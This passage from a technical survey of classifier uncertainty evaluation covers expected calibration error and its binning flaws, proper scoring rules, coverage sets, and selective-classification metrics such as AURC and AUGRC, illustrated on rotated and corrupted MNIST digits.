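For the same predictions, the ECE is 0.130 with five bins and 0.266 with ten. Predictions 9 and 10 account for much of the difference. One is correct with a confidence of 0.58, and the other is wrong with a confidence of 0.45. The first one's underconfidence almost cancels the second one's overconfidence when they share a bin, but both count in full when they are in separate bins.

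### Too few bins and too many

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) constructed an extreme case of this cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. A two-class model makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all correct. With ten bins, all 1,000 predictions fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003, which looks excellent. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE rises to 0.465.

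Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add any. They also measured the effect on a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with the 15 bins that Guo and colleagues had used, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

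With limited data, small bins cause the opposite problem. If each of the ten invented predictions has its own bin, the ECE rises to 0.288, mostly because a single answer is either right or wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are all slightly different but close to 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.32 with one prediction per bin, because four fifths of the bins would have a gap of about 0.2 and the rest a gap of about 0.8.

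Clean MNIST digits make the problem worse, because a good network gives nearly all of them a confidence close to 1. Almost all the predictions fall into the top bin, and the ECE is little more than the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy. For a network with 82 errors on 10,000 test digits, like the LeNet-5 described earlier, the sampling error of the accuracy is about 0.001, so a difference of that size between the ECEs of two methods means very little.

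Nixon and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design on each of several datasets and ranked them with many variants of calibration error. They computed how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For groups of variants with a common property, such as equal-width bins, the average agreement was between 0.11 and 0.35 on MNIST and between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A claim that one network is the best calibrated on clean digits may therefore depend mostly on which variant the tester chose.

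### The forecaster that is calibrated and useless

Even a better estimate of calibration error would have a more basic limit, because a classifier can score zero when its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a classifier ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, it is right 10% of the time and has an ECE of zero. Kumar and colleagues give the same example with a collection that is half dogs and half cats, for which a model can answer "50%" every time. The ECE is also zero if we keep the answers in the invented table but replace every confidence with 0.70, the overall accuracy. The user can then no longer use the confidences to decide which answers to check.

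Proper scoring rules deal with this objection because they reward a forecaster for separating likely events from unlikely ones as well as for calibration. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes over all *N* images and *K* classes:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_{nk} - y_{nk}\right)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. Some authors leave out the division by *K*, which makes scores on digits ten times as large.

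The invented table gives only the probability of the chosen class, so we can calculate only a top-label version of the Brier score, which compares each confidence with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The original classifier scores 0.180, and 51% of that comes from prediction 6, which is wrong with a confidence of 0.96. The classifier whose confidence is always 0.70 scores 0.210, so the Brier score correctly ranks it below the original.

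The score also splits into three parts, which Ovadia and colleagues write as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For the top-label version, with an overall accuracy of *a*, the parts are

$$\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(m)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(m)-\mathrm{acc}(m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

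Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. Resolution is high when some groups of predictions are much more accurate than others. Reliability is the calibration error in squared form, so lower values are better. With the five bins used above, uncertainty is 0.210, resolution is 0.074 and reliability is 0.051. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty and adding reliability gives 0.187, which differs from 0.180 because the bins discard the differences in confidence within each group. The classifier that always states 0.70 is perfectly calibrated only because it gives every prediction the same confidence, so its reliability and resolution are both zero.

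The top-label version can mislead when the classifiers being compared give different answers. The classifier that gives every digit 10% scores 0.09 on it, half the invented classifier's score, because its 10% confidence matches its accuracy. The full Brier score corrects this by giving the equal-probability classifier 0.09 again and the invented one between about 0.035 and 0.053, depending on how it distributes the probability that the table leaves out.

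Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the other common proper scoring rule. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct class:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n(\text{correct class})$$

NLL penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the confidence of prediction 6 in the invented table rose from 0.96 to 0.999, the top-label NLL would rise from 0.589 to 0.958, while the Brier score would rise only from 0.180 to 0.188. Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on extreme probabilities as a drawback of NLL, but that depends on the use. A bank that reads amounts on cheques may well want a heavy penalty for near-certain errors.

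Proper scores have a drawback too, which is that they mix calibration with accuracy. A method can get a better Brier score than its rival just by recognising more digits. Nixon and colleagues want a measure of calibration alone for this reason, and they point out that networks trained to minimise a proper score often end up miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer network that classifies photographs. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and this added confidence isn't justified on new images.

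### Attempts to repair ECE

Other researchers have kept ECE and tried to make it less dependent on the bins. The simplest change is to give every bin the same number of predictions. With five bins of two predictions each, the ECE of the invented table is 0.168. Nixon and colleagues recommend equal-count bins because they produced more stable rankings. In a test of recalibration methods on CIFAR-10, with the number of bins varied from 10 to 50, the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width ones. But equal-count bins don't remove the crowding near 1. In a version that ignored tiny probabilities, the lower edge of the lowest bin often rose to 0.99 or higher on MNIST training images.

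Kumar and colleagues borrowed a correction from weather forecasting. A bin's observed accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance, and squaring the gap between confidence and observed accuracy adds this chance variation to the measured calibration error. The corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the chance part from each bin. The number of test images it needs is proportional to the square root of the number of bins, rather than to the number of bins as with the usual estimator.

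Smooth ECE uses no bins. It estimates the accuracy at each level of confidence from all the predictions, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists speed on large datasets and better mathematical behaviour among its advantages. Its guarantees can still be loose. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the width of the smoothing at 0.05 and states that smooth ECE can then be as much as 0.05 below the network's distance from the nearest calibrated predictor, or up to 21 times that distance. Smoothing may change little in practice. In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), the smoothed reliability plot mostly agreed with the binned one.

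None of these repairs solves the problem of the useless forecaster, and the 2025 review classifies smooth ECE as not proper. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) proposes showing calibration and sharpness (how decisive the predictions are) in the same diagram. The two recalibration methods it compares were much harder to compare using smooth ECE plots, which omit sharpness.

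ECE also uses only the probability of the top class. If a network gives an image of a digit 50% for 4, 40% for 9 and 10% for 7, ECE uses only the 50%. Class-wise ECE makes the comparison for each class separately and averages the results. However, most of the probabilities it includes are close to zero, and Nixon and colleagues warn that these can outweigh the ones that matter.

A low ECE is also weaker evidence of good calibration when the method was designed to reduce ECE. Nixon and colleagues found that recalibration looked better when the test measure resembled the one the method had optimised. The benefit may also not carry over to new data. In *h-calibration* (2025), a recalibration method trained directly on binned ECE for a CIFAR-10 network improved results on the training data but not on the test set.

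### Rotated and shifted digits

In their 2019 experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a LeNet network on clean MNIST digits and tested it on the rotated and sideways-shifted digits described earlier. They compared seven methods:

- an ordinary network
- the same network with temperature scaling
- MC dropout
- an ensemble of ten networks
- SVI
- dropout in the last layer only
- SVI in the last layer only

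The dropout and SVI methods averaged 300 predictions per image. The researchers tuned each method's settings for the best likelihood on 10,000 held-out clean digits and repeated the experiment ten times. A fully connected network showed similar trends.

Accuracy fell for every method as the shift grew and differed little between methods, but their Brier scores differed clearly. SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. Its predictions were less confident overall, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often than those of the other methods. On the notMNIST letters, SVI's predictions had higher entropy, while most other methods' predictions remained highly confident.

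This result is a strong argument for measuring more than accuracy, since a user who looked only at the accuracy curves would have had no reason to prefer any method. It is weaker evidence for SVI, because part of SVI's advantage at large angles may come from labels that no longer fit the images, and the same study found that ensembles did best on photographs.

Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on clean digits. Under shift it still improved on the ordinary network, but nearly every other method had a better Brier score. Guo and colleagues had stated two years earlier that temperature scaling assumes the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Its single constant is fitted on clean digits, which the network almost always classifies correctly, so it contains no information about how often the network fails on tilted ones.

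### Nine perturbations the networks had not seen

Tomani and Buettner (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, tried to train a network to stay calibrated under shift. Their method, FALCON, adds two terms to the usual training loss. The first spreads probability evenly among the wrong classes. The second uses adversarial images, which are training digits altered in the direction that most increases the network's loss, at ten strengths starting from zero. These images stand in for shifts the designer can't foresee. FALCON sorts its predictions on them into bins and penalises the difference between each prediction's confidence and the accuracy of its bin.

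Tomani and Buettner tested FALCON and eight other methods on nine perturbations not used in training, each at ten strengths. They computed one ECE for each perturbation, pooling all ten strengths. The table gives the average of these nine ECEs, along with accuracy on clean digits.

| Method | How it works | Clean accuracy | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | trains calibration on adversarial images | 0.991 | 0.082 |
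| EDL | outputs a distribution over class probabilities | 0.989 | 0.102 |
| MC dropout | averages predictions with random units off | 0.992 | 0.179 |
| SVI | learns a distribution over the weights | 0.989 | 0.184 |
| MNF | like SVI, with more flexible distributions | 0.993 | 0.197 |
| MixUp | trains on blends of two images and their labels | 0.991 | 0.20 |
| Deep ensemble | averages five networks | 0.98 | 0.242 |
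| Ordinary network | trains with dropout and a penalty on large weights | 0.99 | 0.243 |
| Scaling-binning | recalibrates on held-out clean data | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The last row is the recalibration method that Kumar and colleagues introduced to improve on temperature scaling. It did much worse than the ordinary network under shift, which fits the failure of temperature scaling in the earlier study. A careful correction made on clean data can be badly wrong on other data. The ensemble's result is more surprising, because its mean ECE is practically the same as a single ordinary network's.

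Two features of the test may favour FALCON. FALCON's training loss closely resembles ECE, the measure in the table. Pooling the ten strengths also lets underconfidence on mild perturbations cancel overconfidence on severe ones within the same bin. The cancelling could also help EDL, which was clearly underconfident on clean digits.

Other results in the paper still suggest that the lead is real. When Tomani and Buettner stretched the digits vertically and computed ECE separately at each strength, only FALCON and EDL kept it low at every strength. These two methods also had significantly better NLL than the others under strong shift, even though FALCON's extra terms did not target NLL. Under mild shift, all the methods had similar NLL.

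FALCON was slightly underconfident on clean digits. Tomani and Buettner tried to correct this with temperature scaling, but that made it overconfident on images far from the training data. A user may therefore have to choose between good calibration on clean digits and good calibration on badly distorted ones.

### Sets of digits instead of single answers

A network can also report uncertainty as a set of candidate digits. Kompa and colleagues built such sets from Ovadia and colleagues' predictions, each with at least 95% of the probability. If the probabilities are right, at least 95% of the sets should contain the correct digit. The share that do is called coverage (a different measure from the share of inputs that a classifier answers). Unlike ECE, this test uses the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes. The average size of the sets also matters, because a classifier that gives every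 digit 10% has to list all ten, which guarantees perfect coverage but doesn't help identify the correct digit.

All seven methods still had at least 95% coverage at a rotation of 15 degrees. Coverage then fell before partly recovering after about 120 degrees, as described earlier. The table gives averages over all rotations and all sideways shifts.

| Method | Coverage, rotated | Set size, rotated | Coverage, shifted | Set size, shifted |
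|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVI | 71.5% | 4.85 | 75.4% | 5.68 |
| SVI, last layer | 57.5% | 2.63 | 53.5% | 2.33 |
| MC dropout | 55.2% | 2.33 | 53.3% | 2.35 |
| Dropout, last layer | 55.2% | 2.32 | 53.9% | 2.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 52.4% | 2.27 | 53.8% | 2.35 |
| Ensemble | 51.6% | 2.09 | 54.2% | 2.33 |
| Ordinary network | 47.2% | 1.75 | 48.0% | 1.80 |

No method comes near 95% coverage. SVI has much higher coverage than the rest, but its sets contain about half of all the digits. Adding randomly chosen digits to the MC dropout sets for rotated digits until they were as large as SVI's would raise their coverage to roughly 70%, almost the same as SVI's. Most of SVI's lead therefore comes from the size of its sets rather than a better choice of digits.

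The size of SVI's sets is still informative because they grow when the image is hard. They average 1.55 digits for clean images and more than 2 at a rotation of 15 degrees. For sideways shifts, Kompa and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9 between set size and the severity of the shift, and they suggest using set size as a warning that the data have changed. The other six methods differ little from one another. Temperature scaling has slightly higher coverage than the ensemble on rotated digits and slightly lower coverage on shifted ones, so its failure under shift looks less distinctive in coverage than in the Brier scores.

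### Later results

Strong rotation remained hard for newer methods. *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (2023) reports log-likelihoods on MNIST digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, averaged over ten training runs.

At rotations between 130 and 180 degrees, the NLL was 6.00 to 6.57 for an ordinary network, 5.18 to 5.37 for an ensemble and 3.85 to 4.19 for MC dropout. The best method in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*, a form of MC dropout that also regularises the network's predictions, reached 2.91 to 3.03. A classifier that ignores the image and gives every digit a probability of 10% has an NLL of 2.30 at any angle. All four methods did worse than this, partly because some labels no longer fit the rotated digits.

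*Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices* (Kuzin, Isupova and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of combining the predictions of three networks on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. As in the 2019 experiment, the methods had similar accuracy but differed in ECE, Brier score and NLL. Two of the methods use only each network's answer, not its probabilities. Both had worse ECE and Brier scores than plain averaging, though one had a better NLL at large angles. The paper's own method, which weights the networks by their estimated patterns of error, beat averaging on all three measures.

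The choice between versions of ECE can also reverse a result. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) compares Bayesian and ordinary convolutional networks trained on clean Fashion-MNIST images and tested on noisy ones. The Bayesian networks had a lower class-wise ECE than the ordinary ones (2.59% against 5.79%) but a higher usual ECE, which is computed from only the top class (8.03% against 5.06%). The images show clothing, so the figures don't apply to digits, but the same reversal could occur there.

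*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) examines how poor calibration affects active learning, in which a program chooses which unlabelled images a person should label next, often those with the lowest confidence. On MNIST, Bui and colleagues worsened the calibration of such a program by multiplying each image's logits by a random factor. The program ended up with a higher ECE and lower accuracy than their own method, which first picks the images with the highest estimated calibration error. But the random factors also change which images have the lowest confidence, so the loss of accuracy may come from the disrupted ranking rather than from poor calibration itself.

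Some users only need predictions ranked by uncertainty. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, decided against using calibration error because it is hard to interpret and hard to extend beyond classification. They instead measured how performance changes when the system passes its most uncertain cases to an expert. Similarly, a post office that can check only 500 digits a day needs to find the 500 answers most likely to be wrong, and it can do so without knowing whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

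## The view that uncertainty should pick out the errors

If a post office reads 10,000 digits a day and can check just 500 of them, only the order of the confidence scores matters. Suppose 30% of a network's answers are wrong, and the network gives 99.9% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This network is badly calibrated, but a clerk who checks the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence will find every error.

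Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a poor ranking. With some labelled images, a user can replace each level of confidence with the accuracy measured at that level. If the new values rise with the old ones, the ranking stays the same, so a confident error still ranks above every less confident correct answer. Judging scores by their ranking also lets a tester compare scores that aren't probabilities, such as the disagreement within an ensemble or the distance to the nearest training images.

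*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* traces the idea of rejecting doubtful inputs to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition, and uses a rule that Chow introduced later. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of λ, the rule is to reject an image when its chance of error exceeds λ. In the earlier postcode example, λ is 0.1.

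Chow's rule needs a probability. A ranking of the answers by uncertainty is enough if the post office fixes the number of checks in advance, or has labelled images on which to find the right cut-off. But the post office can't tell from the ranking alone how many checks it needs. If the digits arrive tilted and 3,000 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, checking the first 500 in a perfect ranking still leaves 2,500 errors among the other 9,500.

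### Coverage, selective risk and the accuracy-rejection curve

Let *g*ᵢ be the confidence of prediction *i*, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The user picks a threshold τ and accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least τ. Coverage is the share of predictions that the user accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau] \qquad\quad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[g_i \ge \tau]}$$

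The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the accepted predictions, which is 1 minus the selective risk, against the share of predictions rejected. Sale, Hofman and colleagues explain in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) that accuracy should rise steadily along this curve, because with a good score, errors are among the first predictions rejected.

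In the table below, a user rejects the ten invented predictions one at a time, starting with the least confident. The last column gives the generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of predictions instead of the number accepted.

| Rejected | Errors among accepted | Accuracy | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
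| 10% | 2 of 9 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 1 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0 of 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 of 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 of 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises to 0.86, falls to 0.75, and then rises to 1. It falls because prediction 6 is wrong but has a confidence of 0.96. Between 30% and 60% rejection, the user discards three correct predictions and keeps prediction 6, which therefore makes up a larger share of those left. To get an error rate below 10% on the accepted answers, a user would have to hand seven of the ten images to a clerk.

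### Failure AUROC

A curve is hard to rank against other curves, so researchers reduce it to one number. Failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_f = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\mathbf{1}[g_i > g_j]$$

A tied pair counts as half. A perfect order scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.5. The invented table has seven correct predictions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the failure AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Prediction 6 accounts for four of the five pairs in the wrong order.

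This figure overstates how well the classifier's confidence picks out its errors. All three errors are on rotated digits, and among the rotated digits alone only three of the six pairs are in the right order, which is no better than chance. Most of the 0.76 comes from the classifier's high confidence on clean digits, all of which it classified correctly. A score with one value for all clean digits and a lower one for all rotated digits would get 0.86, although it would detect only rotation. Results from a test that pools clean and altered images are therefore not comparable with results from altered images alone.

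Failure AUROC also doesn't measure how many errors a classifier makes. A classifier with many obvious errors can score higher than one with a few subtle errors, although a user would prefer the second.

### AURC and AUGRC

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, takes account of both the order and the number of errors. It is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. AUGRC, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, averages the generalized risk instead. If *E*ₖ is the number of errors among the *k* most confident predictions, then

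$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{E_k}{k} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{E_k}{N}$$

Averaging the last two columns of the table gives an AURC of 0.153 and an AUGRC of 0.110. Lower is better for both. The accuracy column averages 0.847, which is 1 minus the AURC, so the area under an accuracy-rejection curve contains the same information as AURC.

AURC gives confident errors more weight than AUGRC does. Prediction 6, an error in fourth place, counts at every level of coverage from 40% up. In AURC it adds a quarter at the first of these levels, a fifth at the next, and so on down to a tenth. These sum to 1.096. Dividing by ten gives 0.110, which is about 72% of the total AURC. Prediction 10, which is wrong with a confidence of 0.45, contributes less than 7%. In AUGRC an error adds the same amount at every level where it counts, and prediction 6 contributes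 64% of the total.

The measures differ more on errors near the top of the order. If prediction 6 rose in confidence from 0.96 to 0.995, it would move from fourth place to first. AURC would more than double, to 0.337, while AUGRC would rise only to 0.140. In a test set of 10,000 images, an error in first place weighs about 14 times as much as an error in the middle of the order in AURC, but only twice as much in AUGRC.

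Traub and colleagues also derive a formula that links AUGRC to accuracy and failure AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\cdot \mathrm{acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

If two predictions are drawn at random, AUGRC is the chance that the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. The formula's first term covers the cases in which the second prediction is right, and its second term covers those in which both are wrong. For the invented table, the formula gives 0.095, less than the 0.110 above, because it treats coverage as continuous instead of averaging ten steps. The difference is negligible on a test set of thousands of images.

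We can use the formula to compare the two classifiers that failure AUROC would rank in the wrong order. The first, with 99% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.90, has an AUGRC of about 0.001. The second, with 80% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.95, has an AUGRC of 0.028, so on average it lets through about 27 times as many errors.

### Curves against a threshold

Some studies plot accuracy against the confidence threshold instead of the rejection rate. In the invented table, a threshold of 0.9 keeps five predictions, four of them correct. A second classifier that gave the same answers with every confidence 0.07 lower would put the images in the same order, so its accuracy-rejection curve would be identical. But the same threshold would keep only three of its predictions, all correct. A threshold plot would therefore show 100% accuracy for the second classifier and 80% for the first at this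 point, because the second rejects more images.

A threshold plot tests calibration and ranking together, which can help someone who has decided to accept answers above 90% confidence and wants to know how accurate those answers are. But it cannot be used to compare scores on different scales, such as entropy and variance. For this reason, *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) plots accuracy against the rejection rate. Readers can convert one kind of curve into the other only if the study also reports coverage at each threshold.

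### Digits mixed with letters

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) published one of the best-known threshold plots in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and tested them on a mixture of MNIST digits and notMNIST letters. Every answer on a letter counted as wrong, since the networks could only name digits. A good method should therefore give the letters low confidence, so that accuracy rises with the confidence threshold. Ensembles did much better than MC dropout, whose accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds because many of its most confident answers were wrong.

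The test is realistic in that a post office loses money on a letter read as a digit just as it does on a misread digit, so it has no reason to treat them separately. But with equal numbers of digits and letters, accuracy without rejection can be at most 50%. If the network misreads 82 of 10,000 digits, like the LeNet-5 described earlier, more than 99% of its errors would be on letters. With this mixture, the curve would depend almost entirely on whether letters get lower confidence than digits, and hardly at all on whether misread digits get lower confidence than correctly read ones.

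Some of the errors are also debatable. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the members of their ensemble agreed most on the letter I and some forms of J, which look like a 1. Confidently reading a printed I as a 1 counts as an error in this test, though a person who expected a digit would do the same.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) repeated the test with ensembles of ten networks and five independent runs, and plotted error instead of accuracy. The methods differed on digits and letters, but the plot for CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers showed no clear difference between them.

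### Evidential networks

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) used a different threshold in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced EDL. If *e*ₖ is the network's evidence for class *k*, which is never negative, the uncertainty of a prediction is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)}$$

With no evidence for any digit, *u* is 1. With 40 units of evidence for one digit and none for the others, the sum is 50 and *u* is 0.2. The probability of the favoured digit is 41/50, or 0.82.

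Sensoy and colleagues' EDL network classified 99.3% of clean MNIST digits correctly. They then rejected predictions whose *u* was above a threshold, and as they lowered the threshold step by step, accuracy rose to 100%. This result is weak on its own because any method reaches 100% at some threshold if its single most certain answer is right. The important figure is how many digits the network must reject to reach 100%, and a plot of accuracy against *u* doesn't show it. The test digits were also unaltered, so the curve doesn't show how well the method works on perturbed ones.

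Two other tests in the paper are more informative about altered images. In one, Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of a 1 from 0 to 180 degrees. A standard softmax network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both times with high confidence. EDL's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees, so a threshold could have caught these errors, though the test used only one digit, chosen as an illustration.

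Sensoy and colleagues also tested adversarial digits. MC dropout was the most accurate method, but it was confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. EDL was less accurate but gave its wrong answers high uncertainty. MC dropout is the better choice if nobody checks the answers, but EDL may be better if a clerk can check the doubtful ones, depending on how many images the clerk has time for. An accuracy-rejection curve would show where one method becomes more accurate than the other. Sensoy and colleagues left deep ensembles out of this test because they had trained theirs on adversarial images.

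### Rotated and corrupted digits

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* directly tests how well uncertainty orders perturbed digits. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 30 to 45 degrees. They sorted the 10,000 test images from least to most uncertain and plotted accuracy as they added more images, which gives an accuracy-rejection curve read from right to left.

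The paper's own method, NUQ, adds an uncertainty score to a trained network. It finds the training images closest to the new image in the network's internal representation. Uncertainty is high if there are few training images nearby or if their labels differ. The paper compared NUQ with confidence, entropy, a deep ensemble and DDU, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each class in the internal representation. All the curves had the expected shape. NUQ clearly did better than DDU and about as well as the ensemble, which needs several trained networks.

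Because every image in this test is rotated, a score can't do well merely by separating rotated digits from clean ones. The angles are moderate, so few errors should come from labels that no longer fit the image. In both respects, the test measures error detection better than the mixture of digits and letters does.

Caprio and colleagues tested a wider range of corruptions. They trained four Bayesian networks from different random seeds and combined their predictions in two ways. The usual method, a Bayesian ensemble, averages the predictions. Their own method, credal Bayesian deep learning (CBDL), keeps them separate and treats them as the corners of a set of possible predictions, called a credal set. CBDL takes the lowest entropy among the four as the aleatoric uncertainty, and the gap between the highest and the lowest as a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

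The researchers drew an accuracy-rejection curve for each corruption and severity, then averaged the areas under the curves at each severity. They call the digit data MNIST-C, but it differs somewhat from Mu and Gilmer's dataset of that name.

| Severity | Single Bayesian network | Bayesian ensemble | CBDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.879 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.804 | 0.841 |
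| 4 | 0.639 | 0.713 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.495 | 0.539 |
| Mean | 0.597 | 0.762 | 0.788 |

CBDL has the largest area at every severity, though it leads the ensemble by much less than both lead the single network. The areas don't show how much of each lead comes from accuracy and how much from the ordering of the images, because even a score that ordered them at random would have an area equal to the classifier's accuracy. The single network's 0.645 at the mildest severity could therefore result from poor recognition, poor ordering or both.

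Using a separate curve for each corruption and severity also makes the task easier than it would be in use. The score only has to rank images with the same damage, while a post office receives all kinds at once. The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty fell as the corruption grew more severe, when it should have risen. If the test had pooled the severities, a user who relied on this score might have kept the most damaged images and rejected better ones, a failure that tests on separate severities can't reveal.

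### The objection to AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC averages the wrong quantity. Selective risk is the chance that an answer is wrong, given that the system has accepted it. A patient whose diagnosis comes from such a system wants to know exactly this, and someone has already chosen the threshold. A developer who compares methods over all thresholds is in a different position. No prediction has been accepted yet, and the developer wants to know how often an incoming image will lead to an error that nobody catches. Generalized risk measures this. They set out five requirements for a summary over all thresholds:

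| Requirement | What it demands | Measures that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The measure responds to both accuracy and order. | Failure AUROC |
| Monotonicity | Better accuracy with the same order, or a better order with the same accuracy, always improves the result. | AURC, failure AUROC, Brier score, NLL |
| Ranking interpretability | The quality of the order depends on how many swaps separate it from the best one. | AURC |
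| Score flexibility | The measure works with any uncertainty score. | Brier score, NLL |
| Error flexibility | The measure works with errors other than right or wrong. | Failure AUROC, Brier score, NLL |

AUGRC meets all five. AURC's failure on monotonicity can be reproduced with ten predictions. The three errors in the invented table are in places 4, 8 and 10. If another score put them in places 6, 7 and 8, failure AUROC would fall from 0.76 to 0.71 and AUGRC would worsen from 0.110 to 0.120. But AURC would improve from 0.153 to 0.146, because no error would be near the top.

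Whether this is a flaw depends on the user. Someone who accepts half of the predictions gets one error in five with the first order and none with the second, so AURC, which favours the second, suits them. For someone who accepts 80%, the first order is better, with two errors in eight against three in eight. Neither order is better at every rejection rate. Requiring a metric to count swaps means treating all misplaced pairs as equally bad, which fixes the choice between the orders in advance. A user who will accept only very safe answers may reasonably prefer AURC because it weights confident errors heavily, or, better, look at selective risk at the coverage they intend to use. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when some range of coverage is irrelevant.

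Their more practical argument is about labels. On CIFAR-10, they compared MC dropout with DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network with an extra output for abstaining. DeepGamblers was more accurate and ordered its predictions better, but MC dropout had the better AURC because of a handful of the most confident errors, out of 446 in total. For both methods, the images behind the confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

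The same problem probably affects rotated digits. Because AURC gives confident errors the most weight, it may penalize a network that sensibly reads an upside-down 6 as a 9. AUGRC reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets with both measures, and the three best scores changed on five of the six. This shows that the choice of measure can matter, but the datasets include photographs and images of tissue samples, so the result does not establish how much it matters on handwriting.

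### Oracle curves, monotonicity and chance

Another way to judge a curve is to compare it with an oracle curve, the best one possible with the same answers, which rejects all the errors before any correct prediction. For the ten invented predictions, the oracle's AURC is 0.065, and the actual score's AURC is 0.088 higher. Geifman and colleagues proposed this difference, called the excess AURC, in 2018 to remove the effect of accuracy and judge only how the score orders the predictions.

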